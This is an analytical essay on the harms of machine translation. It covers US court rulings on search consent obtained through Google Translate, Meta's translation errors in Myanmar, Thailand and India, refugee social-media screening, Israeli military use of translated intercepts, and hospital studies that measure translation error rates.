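A federal court in Texas had accepted almost the same Spanish a year earlier, in *United States v. Salas Antuna*. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way to Obtain Search* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes how a trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. The driver opened the trunk, and the trooper found nothing and closed it. The trooper then looked up a Spanish question on his phone, pointed to his eyes again and asked twice, "¿Puedo buscar?" The driver said yes both times, and the second search turned up methamphetamine.

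The Texas court held that an officer may use any words that a reasonable person would understand, in context, as a request for permission to examine the vehicle. It added that even if the Spanish was not "legally precise", the trooper had relied on it in good faith. Prosecutors in Kansas cited this ruling. Murguia answered that the Texas driver had shown he understood by opening his trunk after a question in English, while Cruz-Zamora had done nothing comparable.

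This distinction is reasonable, but less clear than it looks. The driver agreed to the first search by opening the trunk, and the drugs were found in the second, which followed the question from the app. But a man who has just watched a trooper search his trunk will probably understand what the trooper means by pointing and asking again.

The verb had also caused trouble when no software was involved. In *United States v. Leiva*, which the Eighth Circuit judges discussed at length, an officer asked in his own Spanish, "¿Puedo buscar su coche?" Experts for the defence translated this as "May I look for your car?", among other versions. The appeals court in that case upheld the search in 2016. The two men had been standing near the car, which had not moved since the stop, so a request to look for it would have made no sense.

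Cruz-Zamora's car was not missing either, so the wrong verb alone cannot explain why he won. Most people beside a stopped car could probably work out what an officer meant from a clumsy sentence. But Cruz-Zamora had said repeatedly that he did not understand, which gave the court reason to doubt that he had worked it out.

### Omaha: which bag?

The *Garcia-Garcia* case began in a Nebraska bus station in May 2017. Kevin Finn, a state investigator, noticed a new suitcase that smelled of air freshener, which he associated with drug smuggling. He found the owner, Adan Garcia-Garcia, in the terminal. Finn questioned him in broken Spanish, pointing to a luggage ticket and asking "¿uno bolsa?", meaning "one bag?" He then used a phone app to ask for permission to search the "bolsa", and Garcia said yes.

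A language expert testified that *bolsa* would not usually refer to luggage. It suggests a small cloth bag, although a speaker pointing at a suitcase could call it a *bolsa*. Garcia had a suitcase in the checked baggage and a small cloth carry-on still on the bus. When he and Finn went outside, Garcia gestured towards the passenger area. Finn pointed to the suitcase, confirmed that it was Garcia's, and asked "¿permite?" ("may I?"). Garcia raised his hands and moved his head. Finn opened the suitcase and found heroin.

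Two of the three appeals judges upheld the search. They looked for signs that would give a reasonable officer confidence: the context of the conversation, appropriate answers, and a reliable source for the translation, such as a translator or an approved form. Garcia had answered five questions through the app without apparent difficulty, confirmed that the suitcase was his, and not objected when Finn unzipped it.

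Judge Jane Kelly, who dissented, thought that Garcia had agreed to a search of the cloth bag. The majority accepted that Garcia had nodded at the crucial moment in the video, while Kelly wrote that he "quickly shook his head".

According to Kelly, after the arrest Finn used the app to explain Garcia's *Miranda* rights, the warnings about silence and legal help that police must give before questioning someone in custody. Garcia said in broken English that he could not understand the app, and Finn decided that an interpreter was needed. The five earlier answers had been to simple questions, so they were weak evidence that the app could handle a request whose meaning depended on one noun.

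### Two stops on a Pennsylvania motorway

When a driver opens a container for police, it can show that he understands a request or that he is obeying an order. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (2021), a trooper on Interstate 80 used Google Translate to ask to "see" the luggage of a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates. Carmenates said "sí", walked to his car and took out a suitcase. The trooper instead pointed to a duffel bag and gestured for him to open it. Carmenates did so, and the trooper saw packages of marijuana.

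Carmenates testified that he thought the trooper only wanted to see the bags, and that he did not believe he could refuse once the pointing began. The app may well have translated "see" correctly, but the trooper had chosen that word when he wanted to do more than look. Elsewhere in the conversation, the app left many of Carmenates' answers untranslated and turned others into phrases such as "the suitcase with the coat over coat".

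The trial judge suppressed the marijuana. He also considered that the trooper had kept Carmenates standing outside in December without a jacket while the trooper sat in a heated car. A panel of appeals judges reversed the suppression in September 2020. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's ruling, reheard the case with nine judges, and upheld the trial judge's decision in December 2021.

The second Interstate 80 case, *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2021), has the fullest account of an app's errors during a stop. Corporal Mark Conrad pulled over Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza in February 2020. He spoke English into his phone, and Google Translate displayed the Spanish and read it aloud. She replied in Spanish through the same app. When she explained that her boyfriend drove trucks, the app produced "My boyfriend is a trailer".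 It translated a plan to call him as a plan to "mark" him, and a question about whether police had stopped her on the journey as one about whether she would "go by" the police.

Conrad then said he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" An FBI linguist later translated the app's Spanish as a statement that he liked to search the car to make sure it was all right. Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh". She testified that she took the sentence as a remark about checking cars in general. Conrad searched the car and found a large package of fentanyl.

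Chief Judge Matthew Brann believed her and held that she had not consented. Even if the linguist's version was right, he wrote, the app had turned a request into a statement, which is more coercive. He called Google Translate a useful tool with "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error". A single translation failure is enough to defeat consent if it happens when the officer asks to search.

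One of Brann's reasons was weaker. He said the government had offered no evidence that *registrar*, the verb the app had apparently used, meant "to search". It is a normal Spanish verb for a police search. The linguist had translated it that way, but prosecutors never called her as a witness, so Brann would not assume that her transcript was accurate and declined to rely on it. Conrad had also been given a translation he could not check himself, but he had relied on it.

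Ramirez-Mendoza still lost, on a separate ground. Under the automobile exception, police may search a car without a warrant or consent if they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Brann listed the smell of air freshener, the single key, the two phones, the registration in someone else's name and the fast trip from California to New York. These might not have been enough on their own, but Ramirez-Mendoza had also shown Conrad a Mexican driving licence that belonged to another woman. Brann found that all of this together gave police probable cause.

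The fentanyl therefore stayed in evidence. Conrad had used the same app to learn that she was travelling from California, which was part of the grounds for the search. Brann evidently thought the app good enough for gathering facts that other evidence supported, but not for getting agreement to a search.

### Kentucky: a nod and no visible confusion

In the latest of these app rulings, *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld a search by Trooper Ethan Whitlock of the Kentucky State Police in July 2025. Whitlock had typed short questions into Google Translate and shown the Spanish to the driver, Ceja-Torres, who answered aloud in English. Ceja-Torres shook his head when asked about drugs or weapons and nodded when asked for permission to search. Whitlock found drugs, and Ceja-Torres later pleaded guilty and received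 a 108-month sentence.

Several facts separate this stop from the one in Kansas. Ceja-Torres answered in English and, according to Whitlock, gave appropriate answers throughout. His answer changed from "no" to "yes" when the question changed, which suggests he was following the questions. Nobody testified that he said he didn't understand. Whitlock also kept his questions direct to reduce the risk of mistranslation.

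The stage of the case also mattered. Murguia was deciding the facts for the first time. The Sixth Circuit judges asked only whether the trial court had clearly erred, and they viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the government because it had won below. The trial judge's decision also stood in the end in *Garcia-Garcia* and *Carmenates*. Much of the difference between these outcomes may therefore come from how one judge assessed a few witnesses. The Sixth Circuit marked its opinion not recommended for publication, which limits its weight in later cases.

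Ceja-Torres's lawyers submitted screenshots of what they said were Google Translate errors. One showed "search" translated as a Spanish word for "register". The judges treated this as a hypothetical error and said that a driver who read it would have looked confused. The Spanish word was probably *registrar*, which means both to register and to search. If so, the translation was correct, though both the defence and the judges treated it as an error.

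Whitlock testified that Spanish speakers usually understood the app and that their confusion was obvious when they didn't, but he would have noticed only the misunderstandings that showed. Brann found that Ramirez-Mendoza had not understood, even though she nodded and said "uh-huh" without asking for clarification.

### Could an officer check a human interpreter?

In Kansas, prosecutors argued that the court should admit the evidence under the good-faith exception even without valid consent. They said Google had made the mistake and Wolting had reasonably relied on its product. An officer who speaks no Spanish cannot tell whether a translation by software or a live interpreter is accurate.

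This is true, so officers can't be required to verify every translation personally. But an officer can still have good grounds for trusting a translation he cannot check. An employer can test an interpreter's Spanish before sending her out. If a driver says "¿Cómo?", the interpreter can find out what the driver missed and tell the officer. If the case goes to court, she can testify about the words she used, and a defence lawyer can question her. Interpreters make mistakes too, as the Danish auditor's findings showed, but there are more ways to discover them than with an app.

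Murguia relied partly on precedent, since appeals judges in his circuit had not extended the exception to factual mistakes by the officer who conducted the search. It is debatable whether this mistake was Wolting's or Google's, because Wolting had typed a clear English sentence. The better ground for the ruling is that Wolting chose the tool. Suppressing evidence gives police a reason to use something else when they ask for consent, although it will not make Google improve its software.

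Kerr reached a similar conclusion by comparing the app with the database in *Herring*. Police keep records of warrants to know whom to arrest, and the records are usually accurate for that purpose. He wrote that Google Translate was well known to give only a rough idea of what someone meant. He called his view a first reaction, but thought the exception should not cover an "entirely predictable" mistranslation.

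An officer who knew no Spanish could not have predicted the confusion over *buscar*, but he could have predicted that the app would get some sentences wrong and that he would not know which ones. Databases also contain errors, so Kerr's argument depends on how often the app fails when officers use it to ask for consent. The argument was easier to make in 2018 than it is now, because translation between English and Spanish has improved. Higher average accuracy would make an officer's reliance on the app more reasonable, but it would not show that the app had translated a particular request correctly.

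Brann's criticism of Conrad is harder to answer because it does not depend on the app's general reputation. Conrad had seen the app produce nonsense several times in the same conversation, yet he still used it for the most important question of the stop.

Murguia accepted that officers might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination. If the app mistranslates either question, the officer can often notice the error from a document or a later answer. If it mistranslates a request for consent to a search, the only response may be a nod, which doesn't reveal the error.

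### What survived of each exchange

To judge whether the driver had understood the officer, the courts looked at what the driver did, what record of the conversation remained, and whether the officer had a better way to communicate. They gave these very different weight.

| Case | Evidence of the exchange that the judges cited | Alternatives the officer did not use | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cruz-Zamora* | Sound and video, without the typed questions or displayed Spanish | Live interpreter | Not proved |
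| *Garcia-Garcia* | Sound and video; the officer could not recall his exact questions | Spanish consent form | Upheld |
| *Carmenates* | Sound and video, including some of the app's English | Spanish consent form in the patrol car | Rejected |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza* | Sound and video, with a transcript | Consent form, interpreter, drug-sniffing dog | Rejected |
| *Ceja-Torres* | The trooper's testimony | None mentioned | Upheld |

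A missing record does not always hurt the side that failed to keep it. In Kansas, the government had the burden of proof and could not show what question Cruz-Zamora had answered, so the missing record counted against it. In Kentucky, the Sixth Circuit judges rejected Ceja-Torres's challenge partly because there was "no evidence of mistranslation". They cited no saved copy of the Spanish, and without one he had little chance of producing such evidence. Under this approach, an officer who keeps no record could be better off than one whose recording shows the app's mistakes.

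Wolting could have taken a screenshot of the request in a few seconds, and it would have shown the court which verb Cruz-Zamora saw and what Wolting typed just before getting a yes. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a 2020 Georgia case that Brann summarized, a certified translation of the conversation helped the government prove consent obtained through a phone app. A record can protect police as well as drivers, but it also needs a competent person to explain it, as prosecutors found in *Ramirez-Mendoza* when they did not bring the linguist to court.

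A printed consent form avoids much of the difficulty because a qualified translator can check and correct it once, and police can then use it at every stop. An app translates each new request without anyone checking. Brann called an accurately translated form that the driver reads and signs the "gold standard" when no interpreter is available. Forms can still contain errors. A Tennessee court rejected one in 2002 because its Spanish was nonsensical, and the Sixth Circuit accepted another in 2011 although it mistranslated "search". The Eighth Circuit judges considered forms desirable but declined to require them.

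Interpreters may also be easier to reach than roadside practice suggests. Wolting testified that he did not know one was available. In *State v. Arce* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), which involved no app, a Spanish-speaking driver repeatedly held out his phone so the person on the line could translate. The detective refused and asked for consent in English, first with "You're good if we look?" and then with "you're okay with us looking in the vehicle". The driver shrugged and said "No problem". The detective found cocaine and $18,000 in cash.

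The detective then tried to read Jeffrey Arce his rights in English, saw that he was not following, and got a Spanish interpreter on the phone. The judges found it inconsistent to claim that his English was good enough for consent but too poor for the warnings minutes later, and upheld the suppression of the evidence. One of them called it a close case. Even through the interpreter, Arce said he did not know what the detective meant when she told him that the outcome would depend on his cooperation. She heard his answer in English, so she knew he had not understood, but she took the phone away and ended the conversation.

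## Posts and intercepted messages translated in bulk, 2018 to 2025

People whose posts or phone calls pass through a monitoring system usually don't know that software is translating their words or that anyone is reading the result, so they can't point out a problem with the translation. Omar Cruz-Zamora could at least tell the trooper in Kansas that he did not understand.

In such a system, translation comes early. Software collects posts or recorded calls, turns any speech into text, and translates it. Other software, or a junior analyst, then searches the translations for suspicious words. An analyst summarizes the results, and a more senior official decides whether to delete a post, refuse an application or investigate a person. The official may never see the original words, probably could not read them, and may not know that a machine translated them.

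A translation error can make a harmless message look threatening, as with the Facebook greeting in 2017, or make a threat look harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system translates a million messages, 100 of which contain real threats. It makes one in a thousand harmless messages look threatening and one in ten threats look harmless. A search of the translations would then flag about 1,090 messages, of which only 90 (about 8%) would be real threats. Someone who knows the language could read the 1,090 originals and clear the innocent senders, but would have no reason to open the nearly 999,000 other messages, which include the ten missed threats. Any system that checks only flagged messages has this weakness.

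### Myanmar: a call to kill becomes a rainbow

In 2017 a military crackdown in Myanmar drove about 730,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, out of the country. That August, someone urged people in a Burmese Facebook post to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) they saw and leave none alive. Facebook's translation feature translated this as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

Stecklow (2018) described the post in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation that found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. The passage on translation gave one example of a mistranslated call for violence, so it doesn't show how often such errors happened. Facebook told Reuters that its translation team was working on ways to make translations accurate.

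An English speaker who saw the sentence about the rainbow would probably have thought it odd and moved on. Journalists, aid workers and researchers who relied on the feature could therefore have read a call for mass murder without knowing it.

It is less clear that the error affected Facebook's moderation. The translation feature was for users, and the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech. A company official acknowledged that this system also struggled with Burmese script because of the way fonts often appear on screen, which made slurs difficult to identify. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, had written in May 2018 that the technology "still doesn't work that well" and that review teams needed to check its results. The rainbow post is good evidence that Facebook's software handled Burmese badly, but not that a moderator left the post up because of a bad translation.

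The day after Reuters published its findings, Facebook admitted it had been "too slow" to act. It said it was hiring more Burmese speakers and investing in technology to find such posts, according to NDTV's *Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*. Facebook had just over 60 Myanmar-language experts reviewing content in June 2018 and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year, according to Global Voices' summary of the company's update. The country had about 18 million Facebook users. The company also reported that it had proactively found 52% of the hate speech it removed there between April and June. This percentage counts only removed posts, so hate speech that nobody caught would not lower it.

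The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018) reported that Facebook had also removed the Burmese translation feature by early September. The feature could no longer mislead readers, but people who knew no Burmese lost a convenient way to get some idea of what a post said. Removing it could not improve the detection of hate speech. Global Witness' *New investigation shows Facebook approves ads containing hate speech inciting genocide* describes a later test in which the campaign group submitted eight advertisements containing real examples of Burmese hate speech against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved all eight.

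### Meta's later errors: two leaders, a royal birthday and "terrorists"

Facebook's Burmese-to-English translation had returned by January 2020, when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar. It repeatedly translated his name as "Mr Shithole" in a statement by the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi. *Facebook apologizes after vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name* (McPherson, 2020) reported that a local news journal's headline became "Dinner honors president shithole". Journalists noticed the error first, and Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct it, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020). Google Translate got the name right, so the Burmese text was not the problem.

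A mistranslation in Thailand that July had more serious consequences. Thai PBS, a public broadcaster, streamed a candle-lighting ceremony for the king's birthday on Facebook under an ordinary English title. Facebook translated the title into Thai that offended the monarchy. The press never published the wording, because insulting the monarchy can bring up to 15 years in prison. Thai news outlets would not even describe it, according to Slator's *Thai Machine Translation Leads to Mistranslation of Social Media Facebook Post*. Thai PBS said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that only users who had switched on automatic translation saw the Thai text, but someone shared a picture of it.

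Viewers blamed Thai PBS for a sentence its staff had not written. The broadcaster complained to the police, who began collecting evidence, and the digital ministry sent Facebook an urgent letter, the Bangkok Post (2020) reported. The mistranslation gave a government that already wanted more censorship a new grievance against Facebook. The minister also complained that the company had taken down only 1,316 of the 4,676 web addresses that Thai courts had ordered removed. Within days he threatened legal action over its failure to restrict content, including perceived insults to the monarchy, according to The Star's *Thai minister threatens Facebook with legal action over restriction requests* (2020).

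In 2023, during the war in Gaza, Instagram, owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, inserted the word "terrorists" into translations of some Palestinian users' profiles. After a friend noticed the problem, a TikTok user tested the feature by writing "Palestinian" in his profile, with the Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". 404 Media reported that the translation read "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". When he removed the English word and the flag, Instagram correctly translated the Arabic as "Thank God".

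This small experiment shows that the Arabic phrase alone did not cause the error. The software may have learned from its training text that "Palestinian" and "terrorists" often occur together. This is a guess, because 404 Media reported that Meta had still not explained the error six days after apologizing. After the user posted his video, the translation changed to "Palestinian terrorists", followed by the flag and "Praise be to Allah". If Meta had already tried to fix the translation, the fix had removed the words about fighting but not the word "terrorists".

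In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote in Kannada on Instagram that he had paid his respects to an actress who had died. The English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* reported that Meta announced a fix on a Thursday. The next day, the translation described the late actress as paying "his last respects". Siddaramaiah's office asked Meta to suspend translation from Kannada, the first language of some 45 million people, until accuracy reliably improved.

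| Error | What Meta changed | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese call to kill, 2018 | Removed Burmese translation, then restored it | None reported |
| Xi Jinping's name, 2020 | Corrected it; reportedly switched the feature off for a time | Said it was still looking |
| Thai royal birthday, 2020 | Switched off English-to-Thai translation for a time | Mistranslated court vocabulary |
| Instagram profiles, 2023 | Corrected the translation | None within six days |
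| False death notice, 2025 | Changed the translation, which was still wrong | An error by its translation model |

The most informative of these explanations is the one about court vocabulary, reported in Thai PBS World's *Facebook offers sincere apology to the Thai people over auto-translate error*, but even it doesn't explain how an ordinary English title became an insult. Meta's apologies in 2023 and 2025 were almost identical except for the language named, and both described the problem as brief. Correcting one output is reasonable when a single phrase is mistranslated, but it could not address the complaint from Siddaramaiah's office that translations from Kannada were "frequently inaccurate".

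His office also wrote to Meta that many users may not realise they are reading a faulty automatic translation rather than the original message. This problem extends well beyond Instagram. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025) reported that Siddaramaiah cautioned citizens that the translations they see are often inaccurate.

### Refugees' posts and Google Translate

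A translation error that labels someone a terrorist is more dangerous when an immigration officer reads it. In 2019 ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can't Replace Human Translators* reported that U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides refugee applications, had told officers to use free online translation for refugees' social media posts. An internal manual called this "the most efficient approach" and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. The instructions were in an appendix headed "Internet Translation Services", according to Splinter's *Federal Immigration Office Using Google Translate To Investigate Immigrants' Social Media Posts*. Google itself advised that the service was not "intended to replace human translators".

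The International Refugee Assistance Project, which was suing the government over the refugee programme the manual covered, obtained the manual through a public records request. It covers only people whose spouse or parent already had refugee status in the United States. In 2017 the country admitted 1,679 of them, about 3% of all refugees admitted. The agency carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year. ProPublica could not establish how widely officers followed the manual, and the agency did not answer questions about whether the manual applied to other refugees or was still in use.

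A draft review of one of USCIS's trial screening programmes had already concluded that automatic translation "was not sufficient". Another review, from June 2016, found that fully vetting two cases with possibly damaging posts had required native Arabic and knowledge of the region's culture, religion and terrorism.

The manual acknowledged that online translation may "occasionally" be inadequate for dialect or colloquial language, and let officers decide whether to ask for an expert. People write most of their posts in colloquial language, so the manual understated how often this would happen. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, pointed out that an officer who doesn't know the language is unlikely to know which posts need another look.

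ProPublica asked language professors to compare Google's translations of casual tweets with their own. An Urdu writer wrote that his parents gave him many spankings and much love. Google translated this as "The beating is too big and the love is too windy." A Persian tweet joked about Iranian officials whose relatives live in the West. It showed members of Iran's elite raising their hands, with the caption "Whose child lives in America?" Google translated the caption as "When will you taste America?"

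A handful of tweets is too few to estimate an error rate, but the examples show which mistakes an officer could catch. The Urdu translation is such obvious nonsense that a careful officer would ask for help. The Persian translation is a grammatical question, which an officer looking for threats might mistake for a threat. The joke also depended on the photograph, which Google Translate did not process.

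USCIS said it would not deny anyone resettlement based on social media information alone. That limit helps, but a mistranslated post could still decide a doubtful case when an officer weighs it with other evidence. Betsy Fisher, the refugee group's strategy director, told The Register (2019) that translating these posts "can mean life or death" for refugees trying to rejoin their families.

ProPublica did not identify anyone whom the agency refused because of a mistranslation. Refused applicants could ask for a review, but advocates said applicants usually received little detail about the reasons. Someone refused partly because of a misread joke would probably never find out, so the lack of a known victim is weak evidence that there were none.

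### Arabic intercepts and Israeli target lists

The Israeli military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to process phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press (AP) for a February 2025 investigation that software transcribes and translates them. Analysts can then search the text for words or patterns and compare the results with the military's own targeting systems.

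AP reviewed company data that showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but did not show which tools or models were used. Microsoft later confirmed that it had supplied the military with AI services, including translation. According to Fortune, it would not answer AP's questions about how its models had helped to translate intelligence or select targets.

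The error that AP described involved an Arabic word that can mean either a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software used the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation at first missed the mistake. The error could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The intelligence officer who told AP about it said he happened to be there and caught it.

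The military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation or other intelligence that it uses to identify a target. In this case someone checked the translation but missed the error. The word can mean the weapon part, so looking at the word alone would not have revealed the mistake. The checker needed the rest of the conversation, and perhaps the recording. AP's sources said it took an extra step to listen to the original audio or even open the translated transcript.

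Such steps are easier to skip under pressure. The intelligence officer worried that young colleagues, some under 20, would jump to conclusions when they had to find targets quickly. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, said that some people might be lazy and others "afraid to go against the machine". He told AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve a single airstrike, but the military was now approving hundreds a week.

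AP did not report that this mistranslation killed anyone, but some retellings go further. OECD's *US Tech-Enabled AI Errors Lead to Wrongful Killings in Gaza and Lebanon* (2025), an incident database entry with AI-generated text, claims that errors in translation and targeting led directly to civilian deaths and links those deaths to the targeting of high school students. AP reported that software had marked students as possible militants because of an exam list with at least 1,000 names, but that the intelligence officer caught that mistake too.

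A later account in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* changes other details. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that a large language model had confused "payment" with "payload" and added people to a target list, but that the error was caught. AP mentioned a grip, not a payload, and didn't identify the software. The original error confused two meanings of an Arabic word, but "payload" is an easy mistake to make because it resembles "payment" in English.

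*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), a shorter version of the AP investigation, also quotes the officer as having seen "targeting mistakes" that relied on wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Neither version describes these mistakes or states whether any led to a strike. AP also investigated an airstrike in Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother. A source confirmed that the strike was a mistake, but nobody connected it to a translation. The only evidence for the one detailed error is therefore an anonymous insider's account, and there is no evidence of deaths from mistranslation. Because targeting is secret, such deaths could have occurred without becoming known.

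The Washington Post had reported wider problems with Arabic about 14 months into the war, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. Two former senior military leaders told the newspaper that an internal audit had found that some of the military's AI systems for Arabic failed to interpret key slang words and phrases. Two people also described an audit, possibly the same one, that found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. The Post gave no error rates and did not say how many of these systems translated text rather than classifying or searching it.

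Senior commanders also could not tell from their reports whether a finding came from a person or from software. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports for commanders omitted that information. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told the Post, adding that even the person preparing a report may not have known the difference.

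Labeling machine-translated findings would have taken little work, since the software already stored the necessary information. A commander who knew no Arabic could not have checked the translation himself, but a label would have prompted him to ask who had. Without one, he could mistake three reports of the same mistranslated call for three separate pieces of evidence.

The military rejected claims that its use of AI endangers lives. It told the Post that the tools had made intelligence more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said that an officer must approve every recommendation. Even if both statements are generally true, a particular mistranslation could still go undetected.

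Even when a translation is correct, someone who knows the language and the speakers still has to interpret it. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic for "watermelon", as a code word for a bomb. "Watermelon" is the correct translation either way, but the software could not distinguish conversations about bombs from ones about fruit. Yet Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had cut Arabic specialists as it hired more engineers, according to three people who spoke to the Post. Its commander from 2021, Yossi Sariel, had argued in a book that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years.

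The checks on people flagged by software also became weaker. Two people told the Post that at the start of the war the military began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a suspect identified by Lavender, a program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant. Analysts spent between three minutes and five hours vetting a recommended target. In three minutes, an analyst can read a translated sentence but can't listen to a long phone call and work out whether the speakers meant a weapon or a debt.

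## Hospitals: measured error rates and harm, 2019 to 2026

None of the police or military cases has a usable error rate, but medicine has many, because researchers can run a hospital's own texts through translation software and ask bilingual reviewers to assess the results. Most have used discharge instructions, the written advice about medicines, warning signs and appointments that patients take home. The researchers made these translations for study, not for patients, so their figures measure how often the software makes a dangerous error and are much weaker evidence of how many people it has hurt.

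### "Your child is dead"

The most quoted medical mistranslation comes from a test, not from a real conversation with a parent. In 2014, Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies of Nottingham Children's Hospital in England tested Google Translate on a list of stock phrases. One was "your child is fitting", which in British usage means that the child is having a seizure. Google Translate turned it into the Swahili for "your child is dead", as The Irish Times' *An Irishman's Diary* recounts. The results appeared in the Christmas issue of the medical journal BMJ, which is known for offbeat research, according to Scientific American's *When Patient and Doc Speak Different Languages, Google Translate Can Help--or Hinder*. Slate retold the example as a scene in a foreign hospital, though it called the quotation hypothetical.

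The test was prompted by the case of a very sick child whom Patil and Davies had treated in intensive care, and who recovered. The child's parents spoke no English and no human translator was available, so the doctors reluctantly used a web-based tool without knowing whether it was translating their complex medical phrases correctly.

*How accurate is Google Translate?* (Freedman) reports a test in which Google Translate put 10 common medical statements into 26 languages and native speakers translated the 260 results back into English. The software kept the meaning in 57.7% of them. It did best in Western European languages (74%) and worst in African ones (45%), with Swahili last. These are rates per phrase, and with only ten phrases, one awkward word such as "fitting" can shift the result a good deal. The test used the older, statistical kind of translation software.

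### Emergency departments, 2019 and 2021

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate after its move to neural translation, using 100 sets of instructions that emergency staff had written for individual patients. The sets contained 647 sentences, and the researchers deliberately included many about medication changes. Bilingual translators translated Google's Spanish and Chinese output back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each sentence had kept its content, and a third settled disagreements.

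The clinicians accepted 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones as accurate. They thought that 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm. These are percentages of all the sentences in each language, including the correctly translated ones. Slate misreported the 8% as the share of mistranslations that could do harm. For Chinese, that share was 40%.

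One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it temporarily, until they could speak to their kidney doctor. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it. The Spanish translation meant "keep the medication", which could be read as either continuing to take it or storing it. The clinicians rated both translations as potentially life-threatening. In a list of three drugs, the Chinese translation left out the name Valium and told the patient to "take 5 mg muscle spasm". Sentences about medicines were riskier than average in both languages, and 6% of the Spanish translations and 16% of the Chinese ones could have done harm.

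Some translation errors began with mistakes in the English text. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", which was translated as a patch on the back in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in each language. But only 4 of the 15 harmful Spanish sentences and 11 of the 50 harmful Chinese ones in the paper contained such a mistake, so the university's announcement, by Kurtzman, overstated their role when it attributed most of the harmful errors to them.

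The method probably missed some errors, because a person translating a clumsy sentence back into English may repair it without noticing. Khoong and colleagues had a second translator review only the back-translations that looked wrong, which reduces the risk of counting the first translator's mistakes as software errors but doesn't catch the errors that translator repaired.

In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Taira, Kreger and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 20 common instructions into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care or as linguists, read the translations in their native language and explained them in English, which avoided back-translation. The volunteers reported the right meaning in 330 of 400 cases, or 82.5%.

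| Language | Volunteers | Statements that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% |
| Korean | 2 | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 3 | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 77.5% |
| Farsi | 2 | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% |

This is a rate per statement, and the 400 readings cover only 140 different translations. Retellings often mention six languages because the paper's abstract leaves Vietnamese out of its results. The overall figure also depends on who volunteered, since Spanish counts two and a half times as much as Armenian. If each language counted equally, the average would be about 78%. The Armenian figure comes from two people and 40 readings, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%.

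Some of the errors would have been obvious to any reader. In Armenian, advice to take over-the-counter ibuprofen for pain became permission to take an "anti-tank missile". An error in Chinese was harder to notice. An instruction to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because the patient's level was too high became an instruction to stop taking soybean because their soybean level was too high. A patient could follow the translated instruction and keep taking the drug.

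Taira and colleagues thought their volunteers had probably made the software look better than it was. All of them could read English well and most had lived in the United States for many years, so they could guess what an American hospital had meant more easily than a new arrival could. The researchers also found that Google Translate had laid out the Farsi from left to right instead of right to left. This made the first worksheet illegible, but a nurse who cannot read Farsi would have no reason to suspect a problem.

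### From one sentence to a whole leaflet

A patient receives a leaflet, not a sentence, so a low rate per sentence can still mean a high risk per patient. If a share *p* of sentences carries a harmful error, and errors occur independently of one another, the chance that a leaflet of *n* sentences has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a 20-sentence set of instructions has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one potentially harmful sentence at a rate of 2% per sentence, and about an 81% chance (1 − 0.92²⁰) at a rate of 8%. The instructions that Khoong and colleagues collected were shorter, averaging about six and a half sentences. On the same assumption, about 14 of their 100 Spanish sets and 41 of their 100 Chinese sets would have contained a potentially harmful sentence.

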